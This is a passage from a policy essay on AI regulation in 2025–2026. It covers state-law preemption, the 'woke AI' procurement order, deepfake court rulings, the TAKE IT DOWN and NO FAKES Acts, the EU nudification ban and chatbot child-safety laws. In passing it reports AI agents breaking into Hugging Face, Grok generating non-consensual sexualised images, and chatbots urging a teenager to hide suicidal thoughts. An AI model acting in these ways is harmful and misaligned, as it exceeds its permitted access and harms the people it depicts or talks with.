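The order also directed White House aides to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The events of July help explain why child safety came first. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection".

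### The legal challenges

By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the order's legal theories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the most important case, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, before any judge had decided the case. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

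The administration may count that as a success, though Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024. Retreating from the law already had support in Colorado, and the lawsuits probably strengthened the case for it.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement that federal law would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the December order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed preemption by the Federal Communications Commission. In September nearly half the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately without overriding the states.

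### Why the opponents agreed, and whether they should have bargained

A general ban on state laws threatens every group's preferred bill. Hawley, who had proposed federal licensing, could oppose a ban alongside civil-liberties advocates who would probably have fought licensing. Musicians wanted strict rules on imitating voices, which some defenders of free speech distrust. The ban's opponents only had to agree that states should be free to decide. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to say what the groups did want. Blackburn's objection was conditional, since she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy.

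A few months after the vote, Leicht concluded in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety groups should leave this alliance, or at least be ready to. He proposed that they accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for a strong but narrow federal law on frontier models, with a requirement such as light testing before release. He thought voters cared increasingly about jobs and children, and that rules for those problems do little about catastrophic risk. If a larger bill needed a last-minute concession, he expected the other groups to give up the frontier clauses. He also expected the campaign group Leading the Future, which started with $100 million, to scare politicians away from safety groups, and the 2026 midterm elections to make a deal harder.

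Leicht admitted that Congress might pass nothing anyway, and that safety groups could lose their allies if the talks became public. He therefore wanted the first talks to be private.

The kind of bargain Leicht had in mind has historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, and are most likely when an industry fears multiplying state rules more than any single federal one. The best time to pass one seems to be after state laws start to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed something close to Leicht's trade in the draft Great American AI Act, which combined compulsory audits with a three-year freeze on state rules about building models.

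Leicht's argument that safety groups had to hurry looks weaker. The states passed three frontier laws without any concession on preemption. Leicht had also doubted that warning shots would help, but other groups took up frontier risk after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, Public Citizen and the online-safety group Heat Initiative joined the Alliance for Secure AI in asking a California court to stop five companies from developing new models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Democrats had just won back Congress, and by 19 November Trahan wanted any federal law to leave stricter state laws in place.

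Safety groups could therefore ask for more at the end of 2026 than Leicht had expected. But they still had no federal law on frontier AI, and developers have much less reason to support one if it leaves stricter state laws in force. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

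## Rules on political content: the order against "woke AI" and election deepfake laws

In December 2025 the Trump administration complained that Colorado's AI Act might force models to give false answers. The administration had already set a political rule that July, when Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy language models with a "woke" bias. Ten months before that order, California had passed laws against AI fakes of politicians. Many supporters of each policy saw the other as censorship. The deepfake laws have done badly in court, but the federal order is harder to challenge because the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator.

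### What the order asks of vendors

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

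The order's first example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. This was evidently Google's Gemini. Google had admitted the error and paused the feature in February 2024. The order also cites a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order is milder than its title suggests. It directed the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A vendor could arguably sell a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

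The budget director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for system prompts, a description of the content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask about any change the developer made to comply with laws other than federal ones, which would cover the European Union's AI Act and state laws like Colorado's.

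Agencies should make these terms "material" to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to remove the system. The guidance is encouraged but not required for national-security systems. It exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, but agencies should still check them for bias. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the guidance to its own contracts.

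Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The omission may be a legal precaution, because a rule that names one ideology as the problem is hard to defend as neutral.

The leading developers did not publicly oppose the order. Within weeks of its signing, OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar. OpenAI published its own measurements of political bias in October 2025, and a month later Anthropic released a test that used paired prompts, the method that Vought's guidance later gave as an example. These tests are weak evidence that the order changed any model, because both companies sell to customers of every political view and had reasons to look for bias anyway.

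### When buying becomes pressure

Supporters say the order concerns only how the government spends public money. The order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This is a good argument as far as it goes. Lawfare notes that agencies use language models to deliver benefits and summarise reports, and that the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses one to help review clinical protocols. Agencies need accurate answers for that work, and no vendor has a right to a federal contract.

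American courts limit what the government can demand of the people it pays. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy against prostitution. The government could decide what its programme paid for, but not use the money to control what the groups said outside it. By that reasoning, an agency can probably insist on a neutral system prompt for the chatbot its own staff use. It would have a weaker legal case if it threatened to cancel the contract over what the company's public chatbot said.

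This line is hard to draw for language models. A vendor can easily give an agency different instructions or filters, but it would seldom train a separate model for the government. The order covers how developers build their models, so a company that changed its training to satisfy an agency would probably also change the answers its other users get. Trump seemed to want this, since at the signing he encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

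State officials have tried more direct pressure. Two weeks before the order, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because several chatbots had reportedly put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might deceive consumers. The December order asked the Federal Trade Commission to develop a related theory, but the theory fits this case poorly because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and consumer law mostly deals with false statements of fact about a product. Even so, a company might change its chatbot to avoid the cost of an investigation, even if the state would probably lose in court.

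Free-speech lawyers call this jawboning, officials' use of informal pressure instead of a law to make a private company suppress or change speech. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it with punishment for protected speech. Persuasion is often hard to tell from a threat, and a company that gives in has little reason to sue. Missouri had itself helped lead a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of jawboning social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected that case in 2024 because the challengers had not shown that they had standing to sue.

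Congress has considered the problem but not acted on it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act has a free-speech section that would require a study of censorship and the jawboning of AI firms (informal government pressure on them), followed by recommendations for legislation (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Members of both parties can support this because each party has accused the other of jawboning. A study might also uncover pressure that companies have not disclosed, but it would give companies and users no new protection while the pressure was happening.

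### California's deepfake laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). The conservative satirical site The Babylon Bee, Elon Musk's X and the video platform Rumble later joined the litigation.

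AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. Platforms had to let users report "materially deceptive" content and respond within 36 hours. The law defined this content as digitally altered or generated media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording. In the 120 days before an election, platforms had to remove deceptive items that were likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances. They had to label other deceptive items. A candidate or state official who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to overrule it.

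Section 230, a 1996 federal law, says that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that AB 2655 did this. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocks the law because Section 230 overrides it. That was enough to decide the case, so Mendez (2025) put the constitutional objections aside in an order that will end if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

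California appealed in September 2025. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the state argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about whether to remove a deepfake. The state also says that platforms only have to act on reports, not search for fakes. X replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a platform's editorial choices, and that platforms would still have to judge whether each reported item met the definition, in an election cycle with at least 866 candidates. X's argument seems stronger, since deciding what to take down is a large part of what a publisher does. The Ninth Circuit had received briefs from both sides by March 2026.

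AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive item about a candidate, an election official or a voting machine sue the person who had distributed it. It applied to the people who posted deepfakes, so the main obstacle was the First Amendment rather than Section 230. The court in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck it down on First Amendment grounds on 29 August 2025 (Mendez, 2025). Because the law singled out speech by its subject, the state had to show a compelling reason for it and prove that no less restrictive measure would work.

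Mendez accepted the state's reason for the law, which was backed by evidence of real deception, including 2024 robocalls in a fake Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters not to go to the polls. But he found the law much too broad. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination, and it required no proof of actual harm. He suggested that California could instead target false statements about when and where to vote, or allow only candidates who had actually been harmed to sue. The order on "woke AI" has a similar flaw, since it names only one ideology. But the order is a purchasing rule, which courts would probably review less strictly than a law that could make private speakers pay damages.

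Supporters of these laws reply that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that convincing fakes, unlike exaggerated cartoons, deceive people. Mendez answered that fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast and are remembered too long for corrections to work. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes and Grok, which add context to posts on X. Mendez found that the state had not shown such tools to be inadequate. But both belong to Musk's companies, which can change or withdraw them at any time.

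The evidence that deepfakes have changed elections is thin. FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom cite a review of 78 election deepfakes by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". But later models make better fakes, so the 2024 elections may be a poor guide to future ones. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) also argues that AB 2655 would restrict true speech about candidates. It cites a Republican advertisement from March 2026 that used a deepfake of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, together with his own words.

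In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law as well, because it discriminated by content and speaker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026). President Biden appointed Park and George W. Bush appointed Mendez, so the rulings do not simply follow party lines.

### Labels on jokes and labels on products

AB 2839 let satirists post deepfakes that carried a disclaimer, but Kohls's lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez agreed that it would "kill the joke". The First Amendment generally protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and having to open with a warning changes a satirist's joke. Park made the same point about Hawaii's disclaimer.

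Danny de Gracia, a political scientist who defended the Hawaii law, thought the objection overblown and wrote that labels would not seriously inconvenience the Babylon Bee, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*. He may be right about most of the site's readers, who know that it publishes satire. But the label would therefore protect few of them, and it would do more good on a copy that someone else had reposted without explanation.

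SB 942, which Newsom signed two days after the deepfake laws, avoids much of this difficulty by regulating companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, give users the option of adding a visible label, and provide a free tool that detects the marks. The legislature later delayed the start from January to August 2026, the month when the European Union's marking rule took effect. The law is much harder to attack as a rule about political opinions because it applies whatever the content's subject, and a hidden mark does not interfere with parody.

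SB 942's weakness is practical. A developer must revoke the licence of anyone who removes the marking function, but this has little effect once people have downloaded a model's weights. A deceptive campaign could also use a foreign or homemade generator. The hidden mark is most useful for showing where honest material came from.

Courts usually let governments require plain factual disclosures about a commercial product. xAI is testing the limits of this rule by challenging another California law, which requires developers to disclose what they used to train their models. A district court refused to block the law while the case proceeds, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. So far, xAI has had less success challenging a product disclosure than the satirists had challenging a label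 on their speech.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Kohls used AI to voice a video that he then published, so the speech was clearly his. The speaker is harder to identify when a chatbot answers a question about the best president. The developer can argue that choosing training data and instructions resembles an editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected editorial judgment. But a developer never sees most of its model's answers, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in the same case whether a choice left to AI would still express a person's view.

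Users' rights may be a better basis for protection, because people have a right to receive information whether or not its source has rights. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company raise its users' rights. Section 230 may also help developers less than it helped X, because it protects services that host other people's content, and a chatbot's developer arguably helps to create the answer.

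If courts decide that chatbot answers have little free speech protection, both parties will be able to use the ruling. California could punish a company for its chatbot's false claims about an election, and Missouri could punish one for its chatbot's opinion of Trump. This is probably the best practical reason for partisans on either side to want strong protection.

### Who objected to both rules

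The Cato Institute is one of the clearest opponents of both the "woke AI" order and election deepfake laws. Its technology scholar Matt Mittelsteadt criticised the order for using federal purchasing to control ideological bias. In March 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit to keep California's AB 2655 blocked, warning that other states would follow California and create fifty competing speech codes. Opponents of state AI laws made the same argument about a patchwork of rules in the preemption fight, but it is stronger here because Congress has already passed a national rule in Section 230.

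Civil-liberties groups took a similar position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called Trump's campaign against "woke AI" a civil-liberties nightmare in August 2025. FIRE's brief against AB 2655 lists two lawsuits from February 2026 as examples of FIRE's work, one against the Federal Trade Commission and one against Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi. Neither lawsuit concerns the purchasing order, but they make it hard to dismiss FIRE's opposition to the California law as partisan.

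Other opponents appear in only one of the two disputes. The Manhattan Institute and Americans for Prosperity Foundation joined a brief against AB 2655, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026). The Liberty Justice Center called that law censorship in *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026). These groups' silence on the federal order is weak evidence of their views on it, since a legal group needs a case before it can file a brief. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supported California in the AB 2839 case but conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than older rules against impersonation.

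Musk's position is easier to explain by self-interest. X fought AB 2655, which would have made it police its users' posts. The purchasing order burdened him much less and may have helped him, since xAI was advertising Grok as "truth-seeking" before the order made that a condition of federal sales. The Trump administration and the state of California each defended its own rule.

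## Rules on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots used by children

Congress has agreed on sexual deepfakes much more easily than on political ones. In 2025 it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. There were two recorded votes against it. A year later a Senate committee voted 22–0 for a bill to keep children off companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

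Few politicians want to defend the content these measures target. The victims include children and supporters of both parties, while an election deepfake usually helps one party against the other. Most large developers already forbid sexual fakes of real people, so a ban would require little change from them. These measures are also easier to defend in court. Child sexual abuse material has no First Amendment protection, and before AI made convincing fakes easy to make, the supreme courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont had upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. The election deepfake laws that judges struck down restricted speech about politicians, which courts protect most strongly.

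### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and the president signed it on 19 May.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. An AI-made image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

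Platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, and companies risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website that day, after its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat and X. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) reports that he also asked them to consider hashing. The law does not require hashing, which gives a removed image a digital fingerprint so that software can block it if someone uploads it again. Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May.

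The act places no duty on model developers as such. It does not require a company that sells an image generator to prevent the tool from making fake nude images of real people, and the company must remove such images only if it also runs a platform.

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worried most that platforms would remove lawful images. The removal duty is broader than the crime, since it has no exception for matters of public concern and does not require a victim to show harm. Anyone requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, but the act sets no specific penalty for lying and gives whoever posted the image no right of appeal. A platform may have to pay if it keeps an unlawful image, but is immune from lawsuits if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Trump added to the worry in March 2025 when he told Congress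 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

Supporters reply that copies spread within hours and that an intimate image is much easier to recognise than a political lie. They add that platforms have handled copyright complaints in a similar way since 1998. But the copyright system also lets people contest a removal and penalises knowingly false claims, and Congress could have borrowed those protections too.

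The other main objection is that the act could lead companies to weaken their encryption, because it exempts email but not private messaging. When a service encrypts messages end to end, only the sender and recipient can read them, so the company cannot look for a reported image. One reply is that the duty covers images "published" on a platform, which private messages arguably are not, and that the FTC can punish only a failure to comply reasonably. That reading is plausible, but an explicit exemption would have been safer.

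### A property right in voice and likeness

The NO FAKES Act would go beyond sexual images and give everyone a federal property right in AI replicas of their voice and appearance. It would penalise people who distribute unauthorised replicas, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to remove them could owe up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. The bill had seven Democratic and eight Republican co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

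Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, NO FAKES has an appeals procedure. The person who posted a replica can contest its removal, and the platform must restore it if nobody sues within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026). But a knowingly false appeal would cost at least $25,000, which might deter an amateur satirist who was unsure of the law. The bill excludes parody, news and criticism, but the Republican senators Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and the Democrat Alex Padilla still raised concerns, mostly about free speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that platforms would remove too much.

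*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists endorsements from record labels, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, as well as OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok. The bill's clause on tools helps explain OpenAI's support, since it prohibits only products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas and would normally not cover a general-purpose model. Yandle's test for bootleggers applies here, and OpenAI might well be less enthusiastic if the bill covered any model that could imitate a singer.

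NO FAKES would also override state laws on digital replicas, except for rights that existed on 2 January 2025, including those under Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Holland & Knight, 2026). Many of the same performers had fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Their positions are consistent because NO FAKES, unlike the moratorium, offers them a federal right in exchange.

### Grok and the European ban

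Around the start of 2026, users of X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, not only those of real people who had not consented.

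Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers and then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use because its requirement to remove images had not yet taken effect, and its definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity or sexual conduct, excluded many of the bikini pictures.

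Minnesota went further than Congress and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, which had already challenged AI laws in Colorado and California, sued in July 2026, claiming that the law violated the First Amendment. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemned nudification apps and Grok but thought Minnesota's law was far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

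The European Union also regulates the tools, through a ban in the Digital Omnibus that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and people who use AI for those purposes. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Unlike the clause in NO FAKES, this provision can apply to a general-purpose product such as Grok. Consent must be explicit, and general permission to use someone's photograph is not enough, according to Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026).

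Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to tackle the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The law professor Philipp Hacker expected the ban to make large companies think harder about safeguards.

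Some digital-rights advocates think the EU's ban on nudify apps puts too much of the burden on victims, who may have to prove that an image identifies them. One researcher wanted the burden of proving consent to fall on whoever made or shared the image, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Many national authorities may also lack the powers to enforce the ban.

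### The lawsuits over chatbots

The campaign for rules on chatbots used by children began largely with bereaved parents. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew him into a sexual relationship. She also told senators that it had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

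In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, remained a defendant. The ruling came before trial, so it did not decide whether the app had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

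The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT replaced his family as his confidant and urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from them, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. In October OpenAI said that more than a million users a week sent messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That figure does not measure how often a chatbot makes someone's condition worse or better.

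### California and New York

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two California bills that took different approaches. He signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require age checks, so the duties specific to minors do not apply when a company does not know that a user is a minor. Common Sense Media had withdrawn its support after amendments weakened the bill.

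Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Newsom feared that the bill might amount to banning minors from using chatbots at all. His concern was reasonable, because a determined user can sometimes get almost any language model to produce harmful output. Supporters replied that a company should not sell children a product it cannot make safe. Open-weight developers had raised a similar problem with early drafts of SB 1047.

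In 2026 California and New York both added rules on chatbots used by children. In September Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). New York had required disclosures and suicide protocols from companion services since November 2025. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which bans chatbots from offering 12 kinds of feature to minors from 1 January 2027.

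New York's new law is closer to AB 1064 than California's law is. A chatbot may not claim to be human, to have feelings or to have a personal relationship with a child, which rules out romantic role-play. It also may not encourage secrecy, produce sexual material, or use health or other personal information from an earlier conversation. Companies must apply these limits to anyone whose age they have not verified and delete age data after checking, according to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). Fines can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can seek to have a chatbot shut down.

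The law's definition covers AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", which probably includes ordinary assistants as well as companions. The law also bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either term (The Indian Express, *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, 2026). A tutoring chatbot might break the law by praising a weak essay too warmly, or by remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Supporters can reply that a precise list of banned behaviours would be easy to evade, since developers can change how a chatbot behaves much faster than legislators can amend a law.

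### The GUARD Act and age checks

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and make it a crime to provide chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm. The Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill and approved it on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Age checks would now apply only to companion chatbots, not to all chatbots, and the bill no longer required chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they were talking to a machine. The maximum fine rose to $250,000 per offence.

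To exclude children, a company has to check adults' ages too. Under the GUARD Act it could use a government ID or information that a bank, app store or device maker already holds. The Software and Information Industry Association opposed the bill because of the risks of collecting IDs on this scale. Padilla voted for it but had doubts about data security. Using an app store's existing records would mean collecting less new data, but users would still lose some anonymity, which matters to people asking about abuse or sexuality.

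The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the EFF acknowledged the revised bill was narrower but still found important definitions unclear. A general assistant can comfort a lonely user even if no one designed it as a companion. Supporters of age checks can cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. But that case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most friendly conversation with a chatbot is lawful at any age.

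Cruz's rival plan, the CHATBOT Act, would have parents manage family accounts. The EFF opposed this too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that Congress should not choose one parenting style for everyone. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers voluntary parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. The paper, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of another patchwork of state laws.

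| Rule | Status | Demands on a model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force, with removal duty since May 2026 | None, unless it also runs a platform |
| NO FAKES Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Offer no product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas |
| EU ban on intimate images | Applies since December 2026 | Build no such tool, and add reasonable safeguards to others |
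| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026 | As a companion's operator, disclose that it is an AI, respond to crises and protect known minors |
| AB 1064, California | Vetoed in October 2025 | Offer children no companion foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| California's 2026 chatbot law | Signed in September 2026 | Assess and reduce risks to children, and undergo an audit |
| New York's 2026 chatbot law | Takes effect in January 2027 | As an operator, check ages and block 12 kinds of feature for minors |
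| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | As a companion's provider, check ages and exclude minors |

### An alliance with different remedies

Parents in this alliance can describe the harm from experience, and several attended the GUARD Act vote. Performers bring fame and organisation, and SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for NO FAKES. Populist conservatives such as Hawley see large companies exploiting families, while Democrats such as Blumenthal see a failure of consumer protection. State attorneys general can act before new laws pass. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harming children, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer laws.

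The alliance is less united on remedies. By the summer of 2026 the Senate had bills for an outright ban, parental accounts and limits on chatbot behaviour. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, while the House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Preemption could also divide the alliance. Roll Call reported that Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine children's protections and NO FAKES with limits on some state laws. Children's advocates who helped defeat the moratorium would then have to decide whether the federal protections were worth the loss of stronger state ones.

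Developers have generally accepted duties they can carry out and resisted rules that would make them lose young users. OpenAI introduced parental controls soon after the Raine lawsuit, and in January 2026 it merged its California ballot proposal on children's AI safety with a rival one from Common Sense Media. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, before any federal law required it. But Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" against the GUARD Act. A ban on companions for children might put a startup that sells nothing else out of business, though a large developer could survive it.

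### Open-weight models

Most of these duties depend on somebody running a service. The developer of a closed model can check a user's age, interrupt a conversation about suicide or refuse to edit a photograph. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this. The chatbot laws still work reasonably well for an app built on an open-weight model, because they place duties on the app's operator, but they don't work when a teenager runs the model on a home computer.

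A developer can remove sexual pictures from an image model's training data, but users can add the ability back with further training and then make images offline, where no company keeps a record. Cnews.cz reports that the European ban covers general systems that repeatedly produce intimate images without major modification. This suggests that a developer would not usually be responsible for changes that users later made to its model, though the Commission's guidelines were still a draft in December 2026.

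Regulators can more easily reach the businesses that help people find and use these tools. On the first day of the European ban, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they kept nudification apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Removing an app from a store will stop many casual users, including schoolchildren. Someone who already has a model's weights can still make the images, and the authorities may not find out until that person publishes one.

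## How the White House came to control model releases in 2026

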